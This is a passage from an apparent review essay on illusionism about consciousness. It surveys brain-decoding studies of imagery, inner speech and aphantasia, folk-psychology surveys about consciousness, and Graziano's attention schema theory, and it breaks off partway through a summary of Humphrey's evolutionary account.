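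*NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test for programs that reconstruct pictures from brain activity. Eight people who had already seen thousands of photographs in a scanner learned to associate 18 letters with 18 things to imagine. Six were bars and crosses, six complex pictures, and six single words such as "banana". The participants then saw only a letter and had three seconds to picture what it stood for. Some of the best programs for reconstructing seen pictures did badly on imagined ones, partly because brain activity during imagery is weaker relative to the noise and carries less spatial detail.

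The following year, Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, described a simpler program designed for imagery, which they fitted to four of the same people. Human judges looked at the picture a person had tried to imagine, then at two reconstructions, one from brain activity recorded while the person imagined that picture and the other from activity recorded while they imagined something else. The judges chose the right reconstruction 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84.2 per cent when the person had been looking at the picture.

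Programs like this one have learned what photographs usually look like, so they can produce a convincing surfer from very little information. That makes the details less trustworthy, though it can't explain the judges' success, because the same program made both reconstructions. The program reconstructed surfers better than birds, which were rarer in its training pictures, and it turned imagined bars and crosses into images with the right general structure but apparently random contents. The score also makes the reconstructions seem more precise than they are, because the judges had only two options. If the resemblance between pictures follows a bell curve, 78 per cent with two options corresponds to only about 10 per cent with a hundred.

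A more basic limit is that these studies compare brain activity with the picture the researchers told the person to imagine, not with what the person says she imagined. Kneeland and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that for words such as "banana" nobody knows exactly what each person pictured, and in 2026 they made no claim to decode what is unique about anyone's imagery. If a woman memorised an apple without a leaf but reported imagining it with one, the usual score would count a decoded leaf as an error. The studies show that the brain contains information about the general content of an image, but they have not yet checked the finer details that people report.

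### Captions for remembered videos

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, came closer to producing something like a report. Six people watched short videos in a scanner and later recalled them. A language model converted 20 captions of each video, written by other people, into numerical features. Horikawa fitted a formula that predicted these features from each participant's brain activity. To turn the predictions into words, a program started with a meaningless placeholder and repeatedly replaced or added words, keeping the versions whose features were closest to the prediction. After 100 rounds it had usually produced a readable English sentence.

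Horikawa then compared each sentence with the captions of 100 videos. For videos the participants were watching, the sentence was closest to the correct video's caption about half the time. For recalled videos, the best participants reached nearly 40 per cent. Guessing would give 1 per cent. Shuffling the words in the sentences lowered accuracy, so the sentences captured more than a list of the right objects.

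To test whether the program was picking up participants' silent descriptions of the videos, Horikawa left the brain's language network out of the analysis. Accuracy for recalled videos fell only slightly. Participants also read a verbal description identifying each video they were to recall, so the scanner might have picked up the effects of reading it. But accuracy was lower while participants read the description than while they imagined the video. This suggests that most of the information came from recalling the video, though fMRI is too slow to separate the two periods completely.

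The sentences were not the participants' own words. All six were native speakers of Japanese, but the sentences were in English because the captions were. Horikawa had asked the caption writers to describe what was visible, so the sentences rarely mentioned feelings or impressions. He calls the method an "interpretive interface" rather than a literal reconstruction of what is in the mind. It is also unclear how the method would handle an unusual scene, such as a man biting a dog, because the language models and training videos may favour common ones.

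### Words said silently

People often describe their thoughts as inner speech. Electrodes in the brain record brain activity much more precisely than fMRI does. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had little or no intelligible speech because of motor neurone disease or a stroke. Surgeons had placed small arrays of electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls speaking, so that a computer could convert the participants' attempts to speak into text.

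The researchers asked each person to say seven short words in several ways, including aloud, by mouthing and silently, and also to listen to the words and read them. For one participant, the computer identified 97.9 per cent of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6 per cent of those she imagined saying, compared with 14.3 per cent expected from guessing. The patterns of brain activity for a word were generally weaker when people weren't trying to speak, but they were similar whether people tried to say it, imagined it, heard it or read it, so the brain did not seem to use a separate code for inner speech.

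Three participants then silently spoke whole sentences at their own pace. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. With 125,000 words, the error rates for the two participants tested were between 26 and 54 per cent. Some of this accuracy came from a language model that favoured likely sequences of words, as the keyboard on a phone does.

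All these people were speaking inwardly because they had been asked to. To test whether the method works on ordinary inner speech, Kunz and colleagues used tasks that might lead people to talk to themselves. In one, a participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. People often remember such sequences by repeating something like "up, right, up". Before she moved, the computer could identify each of the three directions from activity in the speech area better than chance. It could not when she had to remember only one arrow or a line drawing, so the activity was probably not preparation for moving her hand. The signal was stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows in words rather than as a picture. A second participant showed a weaker version of the effect.

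In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen. The researchers restricted the computer's output to number words and stopped it from using one number to predict the next. The numbers it produced still tended to rise as the person counted. This fits the correspondence claim well, because nobody had asked the participants to say the numbers inwardly.

The method worked much less well on free thought. When the researchers asked people to think about something such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when people were asked to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues did not publish this output because they could not tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking. The participants may have been thinking in fragments or without words, or the decoder may have been too weak. A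 better decoder could help to settle the disagreement over how much people speak inwardly, which questionnaires and beeper-prompted interviews have left open.

Brain recordings provide some evidence about how inner speech seems, as well as what words it contains. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people as they repeated syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly. Activity in areas that control speech was greater when the inner speech was louder. The researchers told participants how loud to make it, though, so the extra activity might reflect the effort of following the instruction.

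### People who report no images

Some people say they cannot form mental images, a condition called aphantasia. If a scientist could decode images from their brains too, it would be unclear what her method was detecting in everyone else.

*Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 people with aphantasia and 18 people with ordinary imagery. To check participants' reports of their imagery, the researchers showed each eye a different pattern, which makes people's experience switch between the two. Imagining one of the patterns beforehand usually makes people more likely to see it first. Imagining had little or no such effect in the participants with aphantasia, which suggests that they weren't simply being cautious in describing their images.

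In the scanner, everyone looked at coloured striped patches or tried to imagine them. The participants with aphantasia rated the vividness of their images at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the researchers could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which patch they were trying to imagine, as accurately as they could for people with ordinary imagery. However, the activity differed between the groups. A formula fitted to brain activity during seeing also worked for imagining, and vice versa, in people with ordinary imagery but not in those with aphantasia. When people with aphantasia tried to imagine something on the left, they also had more activity on the left side of the brain, whereas seeing and ordinary imagining rely mainly on the opposite side.

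Matson (2025), in *Mind blindness decoded*, quotes one of the researchers, Joel Pearson, who compares an aphantasic brain to one that does the maths but leaves out "the final step of showing the result on a screen". An illusionist would object that there is no screen in anybody's brain. The data also suggest that people with aphantasia code the information in another form, which would explain the findings without an inner screen. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, reports that they had more activity in areas linked to language and hearing, so they may have been thinking of the patterns in words. Dolan also notes that the groups were small and that the researchers did not track eye movements, which could have affected activity in the visual cortex.

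Scholz, Monzel and Liu, in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, argue that Chang and colleagues did not find imagery of any kind, because the activity did not resemble that of seeing. Other philosophers and psychologists think people can have mental imagery without being aware of it. Nanay (2020), in *Unconscious mental imagery*, says that deliberately picturing an apple is conscious, but that it would be a mistake to generalise from this to every case of imagery. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "imagery", but whether the activity is like that of seeing can be tested.

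The evidence is mixed. In the conference paper *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, Horikawa (2025) fitted a formula to the brain activity of people with aphantasia as they looked at objects, then applied it while they tried to imagine them. Unlike Chang and colleagues, he could identify the objects better than chance, and almost as well as in people with ordinary imagery. He used objects and many levels of visual processing, while they used striped patches and the primary visual cortex alone, which may explain the difference. *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* reports that when blindfolded people with aphantasia listened to sounds, researchers could identify the sounds from activity in the primary visual cortex, although the listeners reported no images. When the same people tried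 to picture what they heard, the researchers did no better than chance. In the conference paper *Aphantasia*, Hong and Yoon (2026) tested only four people, three of them with aphantasia, and could decode the angle of imagined stripes in all four.

In *Aphantasia reimagined*, Phillips (2025) suggests that "aphantasia" covers several different deficits. Many people with it may lack images of how objects look but keep a sense of where things are. If so, a formula that detects the position or angle of a pattern from brain recordings could succeed even when the person is right that she sees nothing in her mind's eye.

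Given these studies, a scientist who found information about stripes in a person's visual cortex could not conclude that the person would report picturing stripes. This doesn't undermine the correspondence claim for people who do report images, because the claim is only that a matching state exists, not that the state always leads to a report. But researchers still need people's reports to know what they have recorded.

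### What a decoder can prove

Bright scenes make some televisions use more electricity, so an engineer with a detailed record of a house's power consumption might work out which film the family watched. The record contains information about the film, but the television does not use the record, and nothing in the house treats it as standing for the film. Brain activity could likewise carry information as a side effect of something else.

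The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued in 2019 that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is not enough to conclude that the pattern probably represents that information. A decoder uses any differences that help it tell patterns apart, including ones that the rest of the brain may not use. *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex* includes a similar caution about its own results. Researchers who can predict whether an imagined thing is an animal have not shown that the brain sorts things into animals and non-animals, because it may instead track some finer or stranger feature that usually goes along with being an animal.

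Other evidence is needed to show that the brain uses the information. One approach is to interfere with the activity. In 1999 Kosslyn and colleagues applied magnetic pulses over the early visual cortex and found that people became slower at comparing sets of stripes, whether they were looking at them or imagining them. Another approach is to test whether people perform better when the information is more precise. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* reconstructed patterns that people were briefly remembering, and did so equally well for people with strong and weak imagery. In both groups, the more precise the information in the visual cortex, the more precise people's answers were. This fits the view that they were using it, though a third factor, such as attention, could improve both. Kunz and colleagues' results on inner speech are more persuasive, because the patterns resemble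 those that normally occur in the same area when it helps produce spoken words.

Even information that the brain uses may not take the form of a picture. In the early visual cortex, neighbouring patches of tissue respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and *Reconstructing imagined letters from early visual cortex* (2019) recovered the shapes of imagined letters from this layout. This supports Kosslyn more than Pylyshyn. But Pylyshyn denied that we can learn how the brain reasons with an image from the layout of cells on the cortex, just as we can't learn what is in a file from its position on a hard disk. Language-like features predict imagined videos and pictures well, which suggests that much of the content is abstract. The most plausible view is therefore that mental images combine some rough spatial layout with a good deal of description.

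Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact about what any brain state stands for. On Frances Egan's "deflationary" account of representation, a computational theory of the brain specifies which mathematical function a process computes, and the brain states that carry out the computation are real. What those states are about is part of a "gloss" that scientists add to connect the theory with the questions they care about. For example, the vision scientist David Marr described how cells early in the visual system could calculate sharp changes in light intensity. Calling the results "edges" is useful because in our surroundings such changes usually come from the edges of objects. In a very different environment, the same calculation might deserve a different label.

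Other philosophers, such as Fred Dretske, held that a state represents something only if its function is to carry information about that thing, which also explains how it can be wrong. On that view, whether a brain state represents an apple is a further fact that decoding doesn't establish. On Egan's view, the claim needs less support, because it is enough that the label helps scientists explain what the person does. Both views allow the correspondence claim, but on Egan's it means only that scientists can identify a state and usefully describe it as being about an apple, not that the state is about an apple independently of their interests.

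Egan's view raises a difficulty for illusionists too. Frankish accepts sensory representations, and he also needs introspective ones that represent those sensory states as having felt qualities. If what a state represents is only a useful gloss, then whether introspection misrepresents anything also depends on which descriptions scientists find useful. An illusionist could accept this, much as Dennett accepted that beliefs are real patterns without being separate items in the brain, but would then have to show why the gloss about felt qualities is more useful than a simpler one.

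The results on imagined pictures and silent words make it very hard to deny that something in the brain matches what people report. Denial is more plausible for free-flowing thought, for small details that a question may prompt people to add, and for the reasons they give for their choices. But the formulas in these experiments linked brain activity to edges, objects, captions and words, and none of the experiments measured a felt quality. If a future decoder displayed a shiny red apple, slightly to the left, exactly as the woman in the scanner described it, it would show that her brain held that information. A realist would say that it also felt like something to have the image, and an illusionist would say that her brain also made it seem to feel like something. Even if researchers discovered what separates her from a person with aphantasia whose brain holds similar information, the realist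 could see the difference as the physical basis of the felt quality, and the illusionist could see it as part of the cause of the illusion.

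## Surveys of what people believe about consciousness

If the illusion of felt qualities comes from how the brain tracks its own activity, almost everyone should have it, including people who have never read any philosophy. Psychologists and philosophers have tested this by asking people where consciousness happens, whether robots can have experiences, and whether pain is anything more than brain activity.

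### Where people put consciousness in the brain

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio wrote in 1992 that the Cartesian theatre is the ordinary person's idea of consciousness. Forstmann and Burgmer (2021), in *The Cartesian Folk Theater*, tested this in six studies with 2,057 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 401 people were given a side-view outline of a brain and painted the areas they thought contributed to their consciousness. They could paint several separate areas or press a button to fill in the whole brain. On average they painted 26 per cent of it, mostly towards the front, and 92 per cent painted a single connected patch. In the second study, 377 British participants began with a fully coloured brain and erased the parts they thought were not involved. On average they left 31 per cent coloured, and 82 per cent left a single patch.

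About half of the British group said their main reason was a vague feeling that consciousness happens there, and 16 per cent gave a scientific reason. People who knew more about the brain put consciousness in much the same place. But everyday language could have influenced some of the drawings. In the third study, people put conscious thinking at the front of the brain and unconscious thinking at the back, which fits the expression "at the back of one's mind".

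Painting one patch is weak evidence of belief in a theatre. In the first study, 89 per cent of people also painted one patch for the control of body movement, and in the third, 87 per cent did so for unconscious thinking. People may assume that each mental function has its own place. Forstmann and Burgmer also deliberately left an inner observer out of their definition of the belief, so someone who had read that the front of the brain matters for consciousness could paint the same patch as someone who believed in a viewer behind the eyes. A 2008 interview study that they cite gives more direct evidence of belief in a viewer. In it, 83 per cent of participants, some of them blind, located the "I" that perceives at a precise point inside the head.

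Three of the later studies tested the idea that results from all over the brain come together somewhere for viewing. In one, 408 people each painted the areas of the brain that they thought process information from one of four senses and the areas that produce the conscious experience. On average they gave 14 per cent of the brain to processing and 10 per cent to experience, but for sight, the sense that best fits the idea of a theatre, the two areas were equally spread out. In another, 198 people adjusted two bars on a timeline to show when the brain processes the sight of a tree and when the person experiences it. On average, the experience bar started and ended slightly later than the processing bar, but almost nine-tenths of it overlapped with processing. The bars were aligned when the task began, so some people may have left them close together. The third study asked 258 people how far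 they agreed that experience comes only after processing has finished. Their average score was 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, so people seem to lean slightly towards accepting this part of the theatre idea.

Some psychologists think people believe in the theatre because they naturally regard the mind as separate from the body. Researchers disagree about whether people have that tendency. Hodge (2008), in *Descartes' Mistake*, argues that people's beliefs about the afterlife do not fit the idea that they are intuitive dualists.

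### A robot that sees red

Believing that consciousness happens in one place is different from believing in felt qualities. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) tested whether people without philosophical training have the philosophers' idea of phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers group seeing red with feeling pain because they think there is something it is like to do either. *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* explains that if phenomenal consciousness is obvious to anyone who has experiences, ordinary people should treat these two states alike.

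Participants read about either a person or a simple robot called Jimmy picking out a red box from boxes of several colours and moving it to a door. In another version, the red box gave the person or robot an electric shock, and they did not try to move it again. Participants then said whether the person or robot saw red, or felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), with 4 for "not sure". Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, lists the average answers:

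| | Person saw red | Person felt pain | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |
| Non-philosophers | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |

In Sytsma and Machery's study, non-philosophers tended to think that a robot saw red but felt no pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have philosophers' concept of consciousness, and proposed that people group mental states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma later preferred a different explanation, that people think redness is a property of the apple and pain is a property of the injured foot, and that both are there whether or not anyone notices them. This would suit the outward-looking version of illusionism, which places the illusory redness on the apple.

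The study was one of 40 selected for a project that repeated experiments in philosophy, and the result held up: non-philosophers were again more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir 2019) extended the study across cultures and also asked whether the robot was "experiencing red", with similar results. But the two groups in the original study differed less than its conclusion suggests. Philosophers, like non-philosophers, were more willing to say that the robot saw red than that it felt pain. Their average for seeing red was close to "not sure", well above their average for pain.

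A common objection is that people may have taken "seeing red" to mean detecting red, as one might say that a phone camera sees a face. Sytsma discusses this objection in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018). In an earlier study, he found that people were willing to say that a robot "sees" a colour as well as that it "detects" or "identifies" one. That does not settle the matter, because people could use all three words for a process without any feeling. Chalmers replies in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020) that even "experiencing red" may be less likely than "feeling pain" to make people think of felt qualities. He adds that people may have concepts of particular felt states without having a general concept of them all.

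Wyrwa thinks these studies leave the question open, because seeing red and feeling pain have other things in common, such as happening automatically and being useful for survival. To find out whether people group states by their felt qualities, researchers would need to ask about all the kinds of states philosophers regard as felt, including emotions, mental images and thoughts, and compare them with states that have no feel. None of the 16 papers Wyrwa reviewed did this. Peressini took a different approach in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014), explaining the concept to participants first, and found that ordinary people have a notion of qualia, but a physical one. Wyrwa objects that, because Peressini had told participants that an "experiencer" is something with an inner life, the study measured how they used a concept they had just learned.

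### Is pain just brain activity?

Chalmers uses the term "problem intuitions" for people's dispositions to make the judgments behind the hard problem, such as that brain activity could not fully explain pain, or that pain could not simply be brain activity. Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021), asked people directly about both. In the first study, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular part of the insula, a region of the cortex, and that every sample of water consists of H2O. Afterwards, 81 per cent agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain is just that activity. They agreed about as strongly with the matching claims about water. In a second study of 64 people, some of whom read no scientific findings first, 81 and 77 per cent agreed with the two claims about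 pain.

Díaz then tried to prompt the intuitions. Another 60 people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that the relationship between them remains controversial. Only 47 per cent now agreed that brain activity fully explains pain, and 57 per cent that pain is just brain activity. Some who disagreed with the second claim said that pain is something more, and about as many said that the science is incomplete. However, the people classifying these answers often disagreed. In a final study of 119 people, 41 per cent leaned towards seeing a problem and 48 per cent leaned against it. People who thought the research was good or complete were less likely to see a problem. How reflective or inward-looking people were had no clear effect.

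Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread, that they come from doubts about the science, and that this suggests there is no hard problem. A 2018 study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo gives some support to the first conclusion. They found that people were less confident that science could fully explain a phenomenon if it involved subjective experience, but for most of the phenomena, the average answer was still that science could.

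The other two conclusions are much weaker. People may have judged the research poor because they already found it unbelievable that pain is just brain activity. Díaz used the measure of inward thinking to test whether familiarity with one's own experience could explain the link. But that measure consisted of statements about emotional life, such as being able to feel close to someone in silence, so it is weak evidence of how closely a person attends to the feel of a toothache.

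The studies also address only part of what illusionists need to explain. Someone who agrees that the feeling of pain is just brain activity still believes in the feeling, so these participants are closer to conservative realism than to illusionism. Their answers suggest that felt qualities don't strike most people as beyond the reach of science, but not that these qualities seem unreal to them.

### Is the puzzlement universal?

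In 2018 Chalmers thought that problem intuitions were widely shared outside philosophy and partly explained by near-universal factors. His 2020 discussion allows for more variation. According to Díaz, Chalmers holds that a good majority of people tend to have these intuitions, at least among reflective people in modern Western cultures. In a commentary on Chalmers, Irvine argues that there is little evidence either way, so researchers should take just as seriously the possibility that some people have no such intuitions. Irvine adds that this possibility does not fit well with the existing answers to the meta-problem.

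Some evidence for cultural differences comes from language. In "Yishi, Duh, Um, and Consciousness" (1988), the Oxford philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century have no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness". The words in her title are the nearest candidates in Mandarin and Croatian. In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Bayne took up her argument and added an example from Chile. In Mapudungun, an Indigenous language, the word *rakizuam* covers part of what English speakers mean by "consciousness", but also includes awareness of depending on other people and the natural world.

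Bayne admits that missing words prove nothing by themselves, since none of these languages has a traditional word for quarks either. But he thinks they challenge the assumption that understanding minds requires the concept of consciousness. Wierzbicka (2019), in *From 'Consciousness' to 'I Think, I Feel, I Know'*, goes further and argues that researchers should avoid "consciousness" and "experience" because these English words cannot be translated. She believes every language can express "I think", "I feel" and "I know".

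The missing synonyms are poor evidence that people lack the illusion. The Moon looks larger near the horizon even to people who have no name for the effect. "Phenomenal consciousness" is not an everyday English phrase either, so by the same test most English speakers today would lack the concept. Wierzbicka's proposal is more informative, because people who can say "I feel" can at least describe a pain as felt. They may or may not think of the feeling as a private inner quality, and finding out would take interviews in many languages.

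### What philosophers and scientists think

Philosophers have had more time to reflect on consciousness than most people, but few of them are illusionists. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, about 4.5 per cent of philosophers who answered the question on consciousness accepted or leaned towards eliminativism, the closest option to illusionism. Functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do, drew 33 per cent, and dualism drew 22 per cent. The eliminativism figure may slightly understate support for illusionism, because Frankish avoids that label and some illusionists may have chosen functionalism.

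In the same survey, about 62 per cent said there is a hard problem of consciousness and 30 per cent said there is not. Most of those who deny the hard problem therefore seem to believe in consciousness in some form, as Díaz's participants did. In 2022, Jolien Francken and colleagues published a survey of scientists, covering 166 people who attended the main consciousness conference in 2018 or 2019. They found considerable disagreement about how to define consciousness, which would make a count of believers harder to interpret.

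These figures are little evidence for or against illusionism, since illusionists expect most people to reject it because the illusion is convincing, and realists expect the same because they think the view is false. The figures are more relevant to whether people learn to find consciousness puzzling, since a much larger share of philosophers than of Díaz's first participants saw a problem. Philosophical training may create the puzzlement, but it may also help people notice something that was puzzling all along, and people who already find consciousness puzzling may be more likely to become philosophers.

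### If the illusion is learned

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks academic philosophers invented the concept of phenomenal consciousness. He defends this view in *Is the 'Hard Problem of Consciousness' Nonsense Invented by Philosophers?*, an episode of the Mind Chat podcast that also features the philosopher Michelle Liu, who has responded to his arguments. If Machery is right, people pick up the illusion from books and seminars, which would support Mandik's doubt that it is widespread. It would also count against theories that the illusion is inborn, because these predict at least some trace of it in people who have never encountered the philosophical arguments.

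A defender of those theories can reply that every brain produces a picture through introspection, but only some people judge that it shows something inexplicable. This reply uses Frankish's distinction between the picture and people's judgments about it. The surveys mostly measure the judgments. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the theories harder to test, because researchers have little evidence of whether people who never make the judgment have the picture.

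Questionnaires are particularly bad at detecting an illusion that people don't believe. Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure will say they are the same length, although one still looks longer. Researchers who had only her answer would conclude that she was immune to the illusion. Díaz's first participants were in a similar position, since they had just read that scientists had tied the character of pain to activity in one part of the brain. Their agreement may show that they trusted the scientists, even if pain still seemed like something more. The people who read no findings also agreed, so this can't be the whole explanation, but many of them probably already knew that pain depends on the brain.

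Wording can also push people towards a problem intuition. Díaz's figures fell sharply when the text mentioned a controversy. *Zombie Intuitions* examines whether people's judgments about philosophical zombies depend on how researchers describe the zombies. It proposes that a word's most familiar meaning can influence people even when researchers intend a different one. For example, someone who reads "zombie" may think of a walking corpse and so find it easy to imagine a creature without experience, whereas "exact physical copy of you" might make such a creature harder to imagine.

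Conversation may be a better test than a rating scale. Chalmers has said that it is easy to get ordinary people to express puzzlement about how brain processes could explain consciousness, and Frankish thinks children come up with some of the puzzles themselves. A researcher could record whether people without philosophical training raise such questions unprompted, such as whether another person's red looks like their green. If many did so in different cultures, the case for a natural illusion would be much stronger. If almost nobody did, illusionists would have less puzzlement to explain, but they would also lose some of their reason for thinking that introspection misrepresents experience. A realist could then say that people had always felt their pains and that philosophers had taught them a mistaken theory about those pains.

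## Explanations and working models of the illusion

Illusionists have to explain how the brain makes people find consciousness puzzling, even if not everyone does. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers tests the candidate explanations by comparing experience with belief. A person who believes that Paris is in France can report the belief at once, without inferring it or knowing which brain processes underlie it. Yet few people find their beliefs strange in the way they find pain strange. A good account of the illusion has to explain why pain and redness seem strange without also predicting that beliefs will seem just as strange.

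This comparison raises a problem for the oldest proposed mechanism, which the Australian philosopher David Armstrong explained with a stage trick. A black cloth hides a woman's head against a black background, and the audience seems to see a headless woman. Armstrong thought that people similarly do not perceive that their experiences are brain processes, and so they seem to perceive that their experiences are not brain processes. Chalmers objects that failing to perceive something does not automatically make it seem absent. Someone whose head is hidden behind another person's does not look headless, and a computer does not seem non-physical to users who have no idea how it works. People cannot perceive the mechanisms behind their beliefs either, yet beliefs do not seem non-physical in the way experiences do.

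Chalmers thinks a more promising ingredient is the way the brain codes colour. The visual system places an apple's colour on a few scales, such as red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to bright, rather than measuring the full spectrum of light from the apple. These scales carry no information about wavelengths or nerve cells, so colours seem to be simple qualities spread over surfaces. Introspection may use a similar shortcut to keep track of which sensory states are alike. Beliefs may seem less odd because a belief is a relation to a content, such as Paris being in France, and so needs no new scale of qualities. The shortcut does not explain why people who learn that colours are not simple qualities of surfaces usually accept it calmly, while most of them find the same claim about their own sensations absurd.

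### The brain's sketch of its own attention

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2024) describes a man, Bob, who looks at an apple and says that it is red. Light from the apple triggers activity in Bob's visual system that serves as a simplified model of the apple. This activity affects the brain areas he uses to think, and then those that control his speech. Graziano argues that if Bob also says he has a subjective experience of the apple, this claim must arise in the same way, because he could neither believe it nor say it unless something in his brain represented him as having an experience. Graziano then asks what real thing, if any, that representation models.

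His answer, the attention schema theory, dates from 2011:

1. Signals in the brain compete with one another. When Bob attends to the apple, its signals grow stronger and have more effect on the rest of his brain.
2. The brain has to steer attention, and a controller works better with a model of the thing it controls. The brain has such a model of the arm, which is how Bob can say with his eyes closed that his arm is in the air.
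3. The model of attention leaves out nerve cells, synapses and competition, because steering does not require those details. What remains represents something with no physical parts that takes hold of the apple.
4. The areas that Bob reasons and speaks with receive this model and no information about the machinery. So he says that he has an inner awareness of the apple.

Such models can persist after what they represent is gone, as when people who have lost an arm still feel one. Graziano imagines a scholar who concludes that these patients have an invisible arm made of ghost essence, and he thinks many theorists of consciousness reason the same way.

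Graziano's group has looked for the model at the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. In 2014, Yin Kelly and colleagues scanned people who were judging whether a cartoon face was aware of an object, and found activity there. When they disrupted the same spots with magnetic pulses, people became worse at detecting visual stimuli themselves. Pulses to nearby spots had no such effect. In 2016, Taylor Webb and colleagues compared brain activity when people reported seeing a stimulus and when they did not, while keeping the attention it attracted about equal. The largest difference was at the temporoparietal junction.

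Andrew Wilterson and colleagues (2021) tested whether awareness helps to steer attention, as the theory requires. A cue predicted where a target would appear, though participants did not know this. When people saw the cue, their attention began to shift towards the target. When the researchers made the cue invisible, it still drew attention, but people could no longer use it to find the target. Activity at the right temporoparietal junction accompanied the shift only when people saw the cue.

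These experiments support the claim that attention and reported awareness do not always occur together, and that awareness helps with control. They are weaker evidence that the temporoparietal junction contains a model of attention, let alone one that represents attention as an inner essence. The region is also active when people reorient to something unexpected or think about another person's beliefs, so activity there does not show what the region represents.

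Graziano also appeals to neglect, a condition that usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain. Patients ignore the left side of the world, and may eat only the food on the right half of a plate, although their eyes and much of their visual cortex still work. In 1988, John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a patient drawings of two houses, one with flames coming from its left side. She said the houses were the same, but when asked which she would rather live in, she usually chose the one without flames. Neglect can affect mental images too. In 1978, Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked patients in Milan to imagine standing in the cathedral square and describe it. The patients left out buildings on their imagined left, then named those buildings when they imagined facing the other way.

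Graziano thinks the damage affects the system that would represent the patient as aware of things on the left. This fits the burning house case, since the patient's brain had evidently processed the flames. Many neurologists think instead that the damage impairs attention itself. Strokes that cause neglect are often large and can occur in several areas, so the condition does not clearly show whether the damage is to attention or to the brain's model of it. These patients also do not lose the illusion altogether, because they still say they are conscious of everything on the right.

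Chalmers has two further doubts. First, people seem to be dimly aware of many things they are not attending to, so awareness looks more like a model of perception in general than of attention. Second, Graziano had said little in his earlier work about why the model should make awareness seem non-physical. Step 3 is his answer, but it repeats Armstrong's trick unless leaving out physical details somehow amounts to representing their absence. Shabasson reports a related complaint from Kammerer, who calls an illusion "sparse" if people draw a wrong conclusion from an incomplete picture, as with the headless woman, and "rich" if the picture itself is wrong. Sparse illusions stop fooling people who know the trick, but the illusion of felt qualities persists.

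### Big and small illusionism

Graziano distinguishes a hard version of illusionism, in which the brain's model of consciousness corresponds to nothing, from a subtle one, in which it is a distorted model of something real. He rejects the hard version because evolution is unlikely to have built the same elaborate model of nothing into almost every human brain. He thinks the subtle version must be true because every model in the brain is a simplification, so he prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion".

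Graziano's distinction differs from Frankish's distinction between strong and weak illusionism, though the two are easy to confuse. A strong illusionist in Frankish's sense also thinks that introspection misrepresents something real, namely quasi-phenomenal properties, so Frankish's strong illusionism counts as subtle in Graziano's terms. Either man's view needs more support than the claim that all models are imperfect, because a realist can agree that people have an imperfect picture of their own pains and still believe that the pains have felt qualities.

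Graziano's further argument against realism concerns how a feeling could affect the brain. Most theories try to explain how brain activity produces a feeling, which he calls Arrow A. They rarely explain Arrow B, which is how the feeling then changes brain activity so that people can think and talk about it. Something can be present in the brain without people being able to report it. Every brain has a complex pattern of blood flow, for example, but nobody can report theirs by introspection. If feelings were something over and above neural activity, Graziano argues, the brain would need receptors for them, much as the retina has receptors for light.

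This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks feelings are distinct from brain processes but affect them. A physicalist who identifies the feeling with a brain process can reply that ordinary connections between neurons do the detecting. Graziano overlooks this position when he claims that the only explanations left are "magic and illusionism," unless he counts the physicalist's feeling as one of the distorted pictures.

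Graziano also thinks other theories could borrow his approach. Global workspace theory explains how information about an apple becomes widely available in the brain, but not why Bob thinks he is experiencing the apple. Graziano suggests that the brain also keeps a simplified model of the workspace, which enters the workspace along with the information about the apple. He extends this idea to integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system unifies its information, but he admits it is unclear whether neurons could detect this or what use a model of it would be. Attention, the workspace and integration are closely connected, and Graziano concludes that the theories describe parts of one process, the deep and selective handling of information in the cortex. If he is right, the case for attention in particular is weaker, because the same evidence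 would fit several candidates for what the brain is modelling.

### Responses that turn inward

Nicholas Humphrey begins with animals that lived long before anyone could talk about experience. Marcinčinová (2024), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*, sets out his theory, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Early animals responded to stimulation at the surface of the body in ways that expressed whether it was good or bad for them.
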